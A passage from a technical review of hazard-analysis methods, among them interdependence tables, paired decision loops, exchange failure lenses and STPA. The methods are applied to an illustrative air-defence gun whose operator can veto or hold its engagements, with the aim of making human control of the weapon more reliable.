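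Two more experts tried the mixed pattern, and the paper's abstract says the evaluation "confirmed" that such patterns best reflect operational reality. The conclusion, however, says the claims for the mixed pattern still need a full evaluation, which is the more reliable assessment given that there were only four experts in all. The paper also warns that operators using the mixed pattern may lose track of who is in control at a given moment, or rely too much on a machine that has handled the early stages well.

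For the gun, the most useful detail is that "approval" can include the operator doing nothing. At level 4, the machine carries out its own proposal if the operator selects nothing within a preset time, yet van Tuijn and colleagues class this level as "in the loop". Their template for "human-approved" execution likewise allows a safety-critical action after explicit approval or once a visible countdown ends. The gun works the same way, but the US definitions class it as operator-supervised. When a specification says "human-approved", it is therefore worth checking what the machine does if the operator does nothing.

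### Who depends on whom

Interdependence analysis is a table that records, for each task, who can do it and who can help. It comes from a design method called Co-Active Design, and Nagy and Miller adapted it for the US Navy's weapon safety reviewers. (This is Scot Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School, not Michael Miller.)

Analysts break the work into tasks and subtasks, then into the capacities each one requires. In a table, they colour each performer's cell green if the performer can do the job, yellow if its reliability is less than perfect, orange if it has some capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. They then note how person and machine can support each other by being observable (each can see what the other is doing), predictable (each can anticipate the other's next step) and directable (one can change what the other does). Finally, they count the paths by which the team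 can complete each task, because a task with only one path is a single point of failure.

In the gun's table, "identify the track" would have two paths, the classifier and the operator. The classifier would be yellow. The operator would be orange with the radar screen alone, but green with the camera and 15 s to use it. "Stop the engagement" would have only one path, which depends on one person and one button. A fixed list of abilities would not reveal this dependence, because people can press buttons reliably.

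Nagy and Miller tried the table on an unclassified scenario in which robots deliver packages. One row covers the computer vision that identifies the recipient, and the remedy is to have a person check the robot's identification. They add that other systems may not allow such a check, in which case somebody has to accept the risk. Drake, Harrison and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of analysis to a crewed aircraft that launches and controls uncrewed ones.

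Under the Navy version, reviewers must inspect the code of any function they rate as critical, which is impractical for machine learning. A function rates as less critical if a person can intervene, so a developer has a reason to give someone nominal authority to do so. Nagy and Miller partly recognise this problem, writing that final approval authority is meaningless if the user lacks the knowledge to exercise it. They also say that the colours are subjective and that the analysis does not completely solve the problem of evaluating learned functions in weapons.

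### Two decision loops on one page

An interdependence table records how the operator and machine depend on each other, but not when. To show the timing, analysts can draw each one's decision cycle, usually as an OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. The gun's machine observes a radar track, orients by classifying it, decides to recommend an engagement, and acts by aiming and firing. The operator goes through the same stages using a screen, a camera and a veto button.

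Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, put a person's decision cycle at seconds to minutes and note that a machine's can be much faster. They conclude that a person cannot be in the loop for a single decision while AI speeds it up, so they propose splitting the decision. In their example, a fighter pilot is on the loop while software combines the sensor readings and recommends an aircraft's identity, and in the loop for the final identification. The proposed display also shows where sensors conflict and how much of the uncertainty comes from missing information, so the pilot can decide which sensor to rely on.

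LaMonica, Drnec and Michael Miller put both loops in one drawing in a 2022 conference paper on military aviation command and control. Their paired decision-loop diagram (OODA²) gives the person and the machine a loop each and marks every point at which information crosses from one to the other. For the gun, with illustrative times and an operator who asks for the camera at once, the crossings are these:

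| Exchange | Sender's stage | Receiver's stage | Drone detected at 3 km | Helicopter detected at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track appears on the screen | Machine observes | Operator observes | 0 s | 0 s |
| Recommend engagement | Machine decides | Operator observes | 8 s | 8 s |
| Request the camera | Operator acts | Machine observes | 8 s | 8 s |
| Camera picture | Machine acts | Operator observes | 18 s | 18 s |
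| Veto | Operator acts | Machine observes | 23 s | 23 s |
| *Firing sequence starts without a veto* | | | *40 s* | *20 s* |

In the last column, the veto comes after the firing sequence has started. An analyst who fills in the times for several detection ranges would find this problem without knowing about ridges.

In the last row, the operator's silence has the same effect as an order to fire. A diagram of exchanges alone would omit this row because it is not an exchange. For this gun, analysts should draw the countdown as a separate action with an arrow to the firing sequence.

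### The method of Larwood and colleagues

Larwood and colleagues think highly of the paired diagram but find two things missing. It does not belong to a defined process that leads from an exchange to its consequences, and it lacks a systematic list of ways in which an exchange can fail. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram, a flow chart with a separate lane for each person or machine.
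2. Mark each arrow that crosses from one lane to another. In a paired-loop layout, each crossing ends at an "observe" step of the receiver.
3. Apply a generic list of failure modes to each crossing.
4. Rewrite the generic failures in terms of the system at hand.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step they use "lenses", sets of questions for examining the same exchange from different sides. They developed two lenses for cases where a machine gives information to a person. The one for machine behaviour has six questions.

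*Accuracy* is the probability that the system gives an acceptable response to an input from a given population. Larwood and colleagues write "acceptable" because some systems, such as image generators, have no correct answer. They want accuracy reported separately for each subgroup, and the training data compared with the data expected in use.

*Bias* means that the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern, whatever the cause. The gun's classifier is biased in this sense because its false alarms cluster on helicopters that fly low and nose-on.

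*Variability* concerns whether the system's output changes when it receives the same input repeatedly. Language models are designed to vary their output. A system with a memory can also vary, because earlier inputs influence later outputs.

*Stability* concerns how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker if the reading hovers around 50%. Engineers can fix this with hysteresis, where the light turns green at one threshold and red at a lower one. Deliberate attacks on AI exploit the same weakness, but there may be no fix for them.

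*Uncertainty* applies to both inputs and outputs. A system should give less weight to doubtful inputs than to reliable ones, and it should report the uncertainty in its output.

*Robustness* means that performance declines gradually near or slightly beyond the edge of the operating conditions. Some learning methods work like a look-up table and have no response to an input that was not in the training data.

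The lens for human intent has one question: does the user intend to use the output as the designer intended? The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Larwood and colleagues do not define these terms, but their example shows that disuse means ignoring the output and misuse includes acting on it without understanding it. Abuse can reasonably cover deliberate use for a purpose the designer ruled out. Teams should write down their own definition of abuse, because older work on human factors often uses the word for automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result.

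### The air traffic control example

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary airport, where an AI assistant recommends changes to the landing schedule. Their inspiration was a real incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it earlier.

In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the assistant each assess the situation and work out where to insert the aircraft in the sequence. The controller then follows their own plan or accepts the assistant's recommendation. The analysts pick the exchange in which the assistant recommends a sequence and the controller observes it.

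Two generic failures apply here: the output is unstable, meaning that the recommended sequence keeps changing, or the controller cannot understand it in time. The team divides the second failure into recommendations that make no sense to the controller and recommendations that take too much thought to understand.

They trace the consequences of an incomprehensible recommendation. At first, the controller merely loses the help that the assistant should have given. If it happens repeatedly, the controller may stop trying to understand the assistant and ignore even its good recommendations, which is disuse. Or the controller may accept the recommendation without knowing what it is for, which is misuse. One fault in the machine can lead to opposite errors, and a designer who guards against only one of them may encourage the other. How often real operators make each error has to be measured, as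 the section on operator error discusses.

Tracing backwards, the team finds two possible causes: data at the edge of the operating conditions, and a sequence that changes with small changes in the input. For the edge cases, designers could add a warning when the system nears its limits, though this may be hard to detect, or design for a wider range of conditions than they expect. For misuse and disuse, Larwood and colleagues suggest training, clearer recommendations, attention to workplace culture, and monitoring for operators who accept or reject recommendations unusually often.

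### One exchange of the gun

The same steps work for "recommend engagement", the exchange in which the gun's classifier displays a drone label and the countdown starts. The table's figures are all illustrative, and its timing row adds to the published questions.

| Question | Specialised failure | Possible cause | Possible effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 20 of 29 recommendations are wrong | Only 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile | Operator spends most of the shift vetoing | Require a second sensor to agree before recommending |
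| Bias | Low, nose-on helicopters often get a drone label | Few such helicopters in the training data | The same crews are in danger every evening | Retrain; block firing in their corridor |
| Variability | A track gets a different label after the radar loses and regains it | Classifier relies on earlier radar returns, which are gone | Gun treats the track as new and drops the earlier veto | Carry a veto over to any track that reappears nearby |
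| Stability | Recommendation appears and disappears | Confidence wavers around a single threshold | Operator loses time, or the drone gets through | Separate thresholds for recommending and withdrawing |
| Uncertainty | A 55% guess looks the same as a 99% one | Screen has no field for confidence | Operator checks the wrong track first | Display confidence; hold fire below a set level |
| Robustness | An air ambulance of an unfamiliar type gets a confident drone label | Aircraft lies outside the operating conditions | Gun fires unless the operator vetoes | Detect unfamiliar inputs and hold fire on them |
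| Timing | Recommendation comes 12 s before the firing sequence | Radar detects the aircraft late, behind a ridge | Camera check takes 15 s, so the veto is late | Minimum time on the screen before firing |
| Misuse | Operator lets the countdown run out on a label they do not understand | Screen gives no reason for the label | Gun fires at a friendly aircraft | Show the features behind the label |
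| Disuse | Operator vetoes everything without looking | Long run of false alarms | A real drone reaches the base | Cut false alarms; review veto patterns |
| Abuse | Unit leaves the console unattended at night | Gun fires without an operator's order | Nobody can veto | Disable firing unless an operator confirms presence |

Most of these rows could go in an FMEA, but an FMEA starts from a part or a function, and several of the failures belong to neither the gun nor the operator alone. For example, a veto is dropped when the radar loses a track and the software gives the regained track a new number, because the veto still applies to the old number. This can happen even when the radar is within its specification, the software is right to assign a new number, and the operator has done the right thing.

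The stability row shows why the tracing step deserves as much time as the questions. Suppose a recommendation appears at 8 s, disappears at 20 s and returns at 30 s, and the operator turned to other work when it disappeared. If the countdown kept running, the gun starts its firing sequence at 40 s, which leaves the operator 10 s for a check that takes 15 s and puts a friendly aircraft at risk. If the countdown restarts from the full 32 s when the recommendation returns, the firing sequence starts at 62 s, 2 s after the drone reaches the base.

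Larwood and colleagues compare this to amplifying and damping, because some designs make a failure grow as it moves through the system and others make it fade. Hysteresis would damp the flicker. If the classifier recommends an engagement above 60% confidence and withdraws it only below 40%, a reading that wavers between 45% and 55% changes nothing on the screen. However, a wrong label also stays longer.

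### How far to trust the method

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method but do not validate it, since they do not compare the failures it predicts with those found in a trial. In a fair test, two teams would apply the method to the same design independently, compare their tables, and later check both against what happens with real operators. Until someone does this, the method's main claim, that it reveals risks earlier, is plausible but unproven.

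The tracing step is the least developed. The paper concentrates on finding the exchanges and their failure modes, and it gives no fixed procedure for tracing causes and effects, arguing that the procedure depends on the system. That is true, but it leaves the hardest part to the analyst's skill, so two analysts could agree on every row of the gun's table and still disagree about whether the countdown matters.

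The questions are not exhaustive either, as Larwood and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, none of the six machine questions covers a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The team had to bring that failure in from elsewhere, just as the gun's table needed a row for timing. They mention time-dependency, resilience, human factors and security as subjects for further lenses. The two existing lenses suit information that flows from machine to person. The veto flows the other way, so analysts have to write their own questions for it, such as whether it arrives, arrives in time, and stops the right engagement.

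These gaps are easier to accept because Larwood and colleagues present the method as an addition to human factors and safety engineering, not a replacement. The method also requires few resources. Its six machine questions and three kinds of wrong use give nine prompts per exchange, or 45 for the gun's five exchanges, which a small team could work through in a few days with only a drawing of the system.

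An earlier list fills some of the gaps. Nagy and Miller sort failures of AI into three categories, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Faria:

- The system produces poor recommendations, which may be biased, skewed or uncertain.
- Operation between person and machine goes wrong, because operators trust the system too little or too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors.
- The system is under attack by an adversary who takes it over, corrupts it, jams it or steals information from it.

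Both lists include bias, uncertainty, ignoring the machine and relying on it too much. Larwood and colleagues describe the machine's failures more precisely and tie each failure to a particular exchange, while the older list applies to the system as a whole. An analyst who reads "poor recommendations" in the older list might not think of a label that flickers or a veto that lapses.

The older list is clearly better on attacks. Larwood and colleagues mention them only as an example of instability, which is a serious omission for a weapon. An enemy who jams the link between console and gun does not need to deceive the classifier, because the gun fires when no veto arrives. The list of root causes that Nagy and Miller use alongside the three categories also includes events moving too fast for the joint decision process, as happened with the helicopter. A sensible table for a military system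 would keep the exchanges and questions of Larwood and colleagues and add rows for attack and time.

Both lists are designed for one person and one machine. At a real base, an air traffic desk or a neighbouring unit might also be able to stop the gun. System-theoretic process analysis handles several controllers more directly.

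## Finding unsafe commands with system-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that could lead to an accident even if every part of a system works. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it step by step in a handbook. Analysts can start STPA with a rough sketch of the system at the concept stage and add detail as the design develops.

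### Accidents as failures of control

In an FMEA or a fault tree, analysts divide a system into parts or events, study each one and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback. The gun does not meet these conditions, because an operator who has just vetoed 20 false alarms will probably not treat the next alarm as a fresh operator would, and each veto changes what the gun does next.

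In one of the handbook's examples, a naval pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. An analyst looking only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

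Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. People, organisations and software keep a system within limits by giving commands and checking the results. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or wrong, or when nobody enforces it. In the naval case, nobody had made sure that the software could not choose a live missile during a test. The theory also covers broken parts, as one way control can fail.

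A controller is a person or program that gives commands to something else and receives feedback from it. It chooses each command by applying its decision rules to a picture of the current situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it is a set of stored values. If the picture is wrong, even a competent controller can give a disastrous command. A Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a road embankment.

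### Losses and hazards

Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders want to prevent. For the gun, these are death or injury among friendly forces and civilians (L1), the loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft (L2), and damage to the base by a drone (L3). Without L3, the team could consider the gun safe even if it could not defend the base against drones.

They then list the hazards and link each one to losses:

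- H1: The gun system selects a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target (L1, L2).
- H2: A hostile drone comes within 1 km of the base before the gun starts its firing sequence (L1, L3).

The 1 km in H2 is the distance a drone covers at 50 m/s in the 20 s the gun needs to aim and fire.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, all of them states of the whole system that its designers or operators can influence. By this standard, "the classifier makes an error" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard. They also advise against words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" because these do not specify the state to prevent. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" would therefore need rewording to be listed as a hazard.

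Analysts reverse a hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. H1 becomes the constraint that the gun system must not select a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target. Analysts also write down what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, the system must detect the mistake and stop the gun before it fires. These constraints do not specify a solution, so the team can still choose between a better camera, a transponder rule and a corridor where the gun cannot point.

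### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. So far the gun's operator has been able only to veto individual engagements. Suppose the team adds two commands for the whole gun. "Hold fire" puts it in hold mode, in which it tracks aircraft but cannot fire. "Release fire" puts it in release mode, in which it fires at any track labeled as a drone unless the operator vetoes the engagement. A hold expires after 10 minutes and the gun returns to release mode, so that an operator who forgets to lift the hold does not leave the base undefended.

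| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Tells the operator when to hold and release fire | Operator's reports | How serious the threat is; which friendly flights are due |
| Operator | Orders the fire-control software to hold fire, release fire, veto an engagement or point the camera | Tracks, labels, countdown, mode and camera picture | What each track is; which friendly flights are due; which mode the gun is in |
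| Fire-control software | Orders the gun to aim, fire or stop | Radar tracks and camera images from the sensors; position and state of the gun | Where the target is; whether a hold or veto is in force |

The commander is at the top of the diagram, followed by the operator, the software and the gun. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The arrows represent information, so analysts can draw them before anyone has chosen between cable and radio. A downward arrow shows only that a command can be sent. The command may not arrive, or the receiver may not carry it out.

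Analysts find missing arrows by starting from each controller's responsibilities, working out what the controller has to know to meet them, and looking for feedback that provides it. The operator has to hold fire while friendly aircraft are in range, so they need to know when the aircraft are due. The base's air traffic desk has the flight times, but no arrow in this design carries them to the operator, a gap the team can see before it analyses any commands.

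### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types: not giving a command, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or keeping it up too long. For the operator's two new commands, analysts might write:

| Type | Hold fire | Release fire |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Operator does not hold fire when the gun is in release mode and a friendly helicopter approaches under a drone label (H1) | Operator does not release fire when a hostile drone approaches and no friendly aircraft is in range (H2) |
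| Given | Operator holds fire when a hostile drone approaches and no friendly aircraft is in range (H2) | Operator releases fire when a friendly helicopter is in range under a drone label (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | Operator holds fire after the firing sequence against a friendly helicopter has started (H1) | Operator releases fire less than 20 s before a hostile drone reaches the base (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Operator ends the hold after the first of two helicopters has landed (H1) | Operator ends the release after the first of several drones has come down (H2) |

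Each entry names the controller, the type of unsafe command, the command itself, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, since a command that is unsafe in every context should not be in the design. It has to describe the actual situation rather than what the operator believes. "Operator does not hold fire because they think the gun is already on hold" would be a poor entry, because it mixes the unsafe command with one possible cause and could lead analysts to overlook the others.

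The bottom row applies only to commands that continue over time. If "hold" and "release" are separate button presses, ending a hold too soon is the same as releasing fire too early, and analysts can record it as an early release. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". That claim doesn't extend to the contexts in which commands are given, so an analyst who doesn't think of a second helicopter will not write the entry about it.

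Analysts keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. For example, an operator who releases fire with a helicopter in range might still veto the engagement, but the camera may be slow or the operator busy.

### Tracing a command to an outdated belief

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may have failed, followed a bad rule, received a bad command from a higher-level controller, or had an incorrect model of the situation. In the last case, analysts look at the feedback, which may have been false, late, misread, ignored or missing from the design.

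In the first entry in the table, the operator does not hold fire as a helicopter approaches. At 18:00 the operator orders a hold because the helicopter is due at 18:05, but it is late. At 18:10 the hold expires and the gun returns to release mode. The only sign of this is a word that changes in the corner of the screen. At 18:12 the radar detects the helicopter and the classifier labels it a drone. A countdown appears, but the software displays countdowns in hold mode too, so the operator still believes that the gun cannot fire and takes time to identify the aircraft.

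That belief had been true two minutes earlier. Engineers call this "mode confusion", and Leveson and Thomas warn that it can arise when automation changes modes without an order from the person in charge. They cite the loss of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked a pressure probe and the autopilot switched itself off. The flight control system kept working, but in a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

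Reversing the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the operator must hold fire whenever an approaching friendly helicopter is labeled as a drone and the system is in release mode. Engineers cannot build that into an operator, but the scenario leads to a software constraint that they can build and test. The fire-control software must never switch from hold to release unless the operator orders it.

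Under the new constraint, a forgotten hold leaves the base undefended (H2), so the team repeats the analysis and adds another constraint. In hold mode, the software must sound an alarm before any track with a drone label comes within 2 km. If the drone is flying at 50 m/s, the operator then has at least 20 s to check the track, which takes 15 s with the camera, and release fire before the gun has to start its sequence.

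Analysts also examine correct commands that have no effect. When the helicopter came over the ridge, the gun did not respond to a veto that arrived 3 s into the firing sequence, so analysts have to ask why it stops accepting vetoes at that point. If aiming takes up the first 15 s of the sequence (an illustrative figure), a gun that accepted vetoes until the first shot would have saved the helicopter with 12 s to spare, without having to exclude any drones as targets.

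For security, the handbook adds the question of whether an enemy could cause each scenario. For example, an enemy could send a false "hold active" message to make the operator relax. This covers some of what Larwood and colleagues leave out about attacks.

### Control loops in the classifier's training

A diagram of the gun in operation leaves out the people who trained its classifier. This omission is common. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned functions, and all but two modelled only the system in operation.

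DeepSTPA, a proposed extension of the method, adds control loops for the stages of machine learning, from data preparation to deployment, and for the layers inside the network. In one such loop for the gun, the developers would be the controller, their command would be to approve the retrained classifier, and the test results would be their feedback. Approving the classifier would be an unsafe control action if the test data contained hardly any helicopters seen nose-on.

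Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an existing STPA of an automatic emergency brake, mainly by checking which control actions each could model. They reason that modelling more control actions may help analysts find more hazards. That is plausible, but the comparison does not show whether the additional hazards matter.

### Why a wrong command can look right

"The operator was confused" is a poor explanation, because it does not tell designers what to change. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person who takes it. Their analysts ask three questions, and for the operator at 18:12 the answers are these:

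- How did the person choose the action? The operator followed a sensible rule: when the gun cannot fire, identify the aircraft before doing anything else.
- What did the person believe about the system? The operator believed that the gun was on hold and that it would stay there until someone released it. The first belief concerns the gun's state and the second how it behaves.
- How did the person come to believe it? The operator had ordered the hold, nothing noticeable had happened since, and training may never have covered a hold that expires.

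Each answer has a different remedy. The team could change the rule so that operators veto first and identify later, correct the belief about expiry through training, or make the mode change impossible to miss. Training is probably the weakest of the three, since an operator who knows that holds expire still has to keep track of the time.

Leveson and Thomas add that people tend to assume their command has taken effect and update their mental model without noticing. Engineers can check software for this assumption, but it is much harder to rule out in people. Feedback can also influence behaviour in ways that are easy to blame on the user. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots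 braked harder and for longer, and stronger pedals would not have changed that.

Controls also give feedback. Thomas (2018) discusses a car's gear lever that returns to the same position after each use, so drivers cannot tell the gear from the lever. The US road safety regulator found that the lever gave "poor tactile and visual feedback" and made drivers more likely to select the wrong gear. The Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out. For the gun, a switch that stays where the operator puts it seems an improvement, but it needs the new constraint on the software. If the software can end a hold by itself, the switch will still point to "hold" after the gun has returned to release mode.

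France and Thomas demonstrated the extension on pilots' control of pitch in scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. An accident with known causes is a good illustration but a weak test, because analysts already know the causes they have to find. In a separate thesis, France used the extension to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. This comparison is closer to what a design team needs, because the team has to choose between versions before any has had an accident.

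### Several controllers

Suppose the base gives its air traffic desk a console that can also hold and release fire. The operator no longer depends on being told about late helicopters, but two controllers can now contradict each other. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, identify nine kinds of interaction that analysts should examine in such teams. At the gun they could look like this:

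| Interaction | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Operator and desk need the same picture of friendly flights | Desk expects two helicopters, operator expects one |
| Lateral coordination | Desk tells the operator that a flight is late, without giving an order | Message arrives after the hold has expired |
| Mutually closing control loops | Desk watches the airspace while the operator controls the gun | Desk assumes that the operator has acted on its warning |
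| Shared authority | Both can hold and release fire | Operator lifts a hold that the desk still needs |
| Transfer of authority | Operator hands over to the next shift | New operator does not know that a hold is about to expire |
| Dynamic authority | Desk may release fire only during a mass attack | They disagree about whether the attack is over |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Desk takes charge of the operator in an emergency | Operator treats an order as a suggestion |
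| Dynamic membership | A neighbouring unit's gun joins the defence | The new gun never received the hold |
| Dynamic connectivity | Radio contact between desk and gun comes and goes | The desk's hold is lost |

Kopeikin and colleagues also look for unsafe combinations of commands. Two controllers can each give or not give each of two commands, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In one, neither the operator nor the desk orders a hold, perhaps because each assumes the other has. In another, the desk orders a hold for a helicopter while the operator releases fire against a drone. Each command is correct for the aircraft its sender has in mind, and the outcome depends on which one the software obeys. Eight more combinations concern timing, such as one controller ending a command before the other starts one. A third controller raises the 16 combinations to 64, so the team wrote an algorithm to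 manage this growth and automate part of the search.

To see whether these interactions occur in practice, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Designs not yet in service had more complex interactions than designs already flying. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but the result suggests that the problem will grow.

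Transfers of authority need particular care because the two sides must exchange so much information. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, list intent, rules, plans, and the capabilities and limits of the equipment. Two operators can discuss all this at a change of shift, but a machine that hands control to a person may have only a screen and a few seconds to convey it.

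### Two studies of drone operators

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to one operator who supervises several drones. The analysis uses an abstract model, without real drones or operators. In the model, the operator gives the mission's goals, software develops a plan, and the operator approves or rejects it. From this short description, the paper derives 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

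In three of the scenarios, the operator could approve a plan too late. A plan might become urgent while it waits for approval, without any alert. The software might revise the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking a version. Or circumstances might change between approval and execution, for instance because the system allows approval far in advance. One recommendation is an alert for tasks that become urgent. The accompanying questions include what form the alert should take and who has to check that an approved plan still makes sense. None of these scenarios requires anything to fail, and analysts can raise all of them before anyone designs the interface.

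According to Johnson and colleagues, the few earlier hazard analyses of such systems had assumed that accidents follow a straight chain of causes. Their study shows that STPA produces many useful questions early on. But Johnson and colleagues did not carry out an FMEA or a fault tree analysis of the same model, so it is unclear how many of those questions an older method would have missed.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed real operators during a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The course consisted of a day and a half of lessons, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees controlled up to three drones and took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. The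 researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and analysed them with STPA-Coordination, an older extension of STPA. Its nine elements, which include authority, communication and predictability, differ from the nine interactions above.

The team found problems in all nine elements. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially when they swapped roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but sometimes they were so frequent that operators missed other cues. Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a task would continue. The team recommended clearer displays of task status and authority, training with an opponent who adapts, and stronger fail-safe functions.

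Stensrud and colleagues do not say how many scenarios or constraints they produced. They conclude that the constraints and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity about authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also say that FMEA and fault trees cannot deal adequately with failures of coordination, but they did not try either method on the same course. The problems they observed are stronger evidence because they happened to real operators.

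### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

The strongest claims for STPA come from its developers, Leveson and Thomas. They write that in every evaluation, analysts using STPA found all the causes that fault trees, FMECA and other older methods had found, and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some evaluations, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those who used STPA found its cause. Leveson and Thomas also write that STPA took much less time and money than the older methods.

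Keeping the accident secret is good design because it prevents analysts from working backwards from a known answer. But the handbook gives no team sizes, hours or numbers of causes, and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. Without those details, readers cannot rule out that the STPA team did better because it was more skilled than the FMEA team. The claim would also be more credible if it came from people who had not invented the method.

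Scenario counts are inconclusive too. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, one of the three scenarios about late approval contains five separate reasons why an approved plan might go out of date, so an analyst could count it as one scenario or as five. A longer list may also contain more trivial entries.

Leveson and Thomas also argue on theoretical grounds that a method based on STAMP can include everything the older methods find, because chains of failures are a special case of inadequate control. This coverage is not guaranteed, since an analyst who works backwards from hazards may stop before reaching the corroded contact in the veto button. An FMEA includes the button because it has a row for every part. For the gun, it is sensible to use STPA for commands and beliefs and to keep the FMEA for hardware.

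### Objections

The results depend on who does the analysis. Every analyst works from the same four types of unsafe control action but has to supply the contexts and causes from their own knowledge. A team that has never encountered an expiring hold could fill in the whole table and miss the operator's mistake at 18:12. Leveson and Thomas say that their guide to causes is almost certainly incomplete and should not serve as a checklist, and they sensibly recommend involving human factors experts and people who know the system.

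The output can also be very long. An abstract model of one operator and a few drones produced 130 scenarios, and real weapons have more controllers and more commands. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with broad commands and adding detail only where needed. They argue that working backwards from hazards produces far fewer entries than listing everything that could go wrong. Because each entry is linked to a loss, a team can start with the entries linked to the deadliest losses, but it still needs a way to rank entries that lead to the same loss.

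Another complaint is that STPA does not suit systems of systems, in which separately built machines work together. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, tried STPA on a quarry where self-driving haulers work alongside machines with human drivers. An operator can ask the fleet's control system for remote control of one hauler. The first brainstorming session on a simplified version of this handover produced 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the control system hands over a hauler that nobody has asked for, which can leave it moving with no one in control.

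Baumgart and Punnekkat find STPA useful but object that analysts examine one command at a time and do not model the machines' states. Analysts could therefore miss two machines holding conflicting information about who is in control, or a deadlock in which each waits for the other. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding Petri nets, diagrams that let engineers check how the states of several machines change together. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, also argues that STPA has a fundamental limitation when applied to distributed systems of people and machines.

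The objection is partly out of date, because the search for unsafe combinations covers several commands at once. Analysts can also include a machine's state in the context of an unsafe control action, as with release mode in the gun's table. But filling in a table does not guarantee that analysts have considered every sequence of states. If guns from several manufacturers shared one airspace, a formal check of their modes would be worth the effort.

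The most practical objection to STPA for military programmes is that it produces no probabilities. In *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process*, Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023) compared its output with the European criteria for certifying military aircraft and found that it could meet the requirements for qualitative analysis but not those for quantitative analysis. They suggest attaching reliability block diagrams to selected scenarios. These diagrams show which components must work for a function to succeed and which can substitute for one another.

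Suppose a hold has to pass through a console that works 99.9% of the time, a radio link that works 99% of the time and a gun controller that works 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that the hold gets through is

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.988

A second, independent radio link would raise the combined reliability of the links to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999 and that of the whole path to about 0.998. Failed holds would fall from about 12 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but a certifying authority could check real ones in the same way.

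Pšenička and colleagues admit that such numbers become questionable for software and human factors. The second radio link doesn't help if an operator fails to send a hold command because they believe one is already in force. STPA can reveal that this might happen, but analysts need other methods to estimate how often.

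## Estimating operator error, overload and misplaced trust

Analysts can use STPA to find that an operator might fail to stop the gun, but an authority that has to approve the gun will also want to know how often that would happen. The gun's fault tree assumed that the operator misses one veto in ten. To support or replace that figure, analysts describe the operator's job step by step, list the likely errors, check whether the steps fit into the time available, and then estimate a probability.

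### The operator's job in steps

Hierarchical task analysis describes a job as goals, the operations that achieve them, and plans that order the operations. Analysts start with the overall goal and keep dividing it until more detail would not help. According to *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, an account of the method's principles, the purpose is to find the subgoals that contribute most to error so that designers can work on them.

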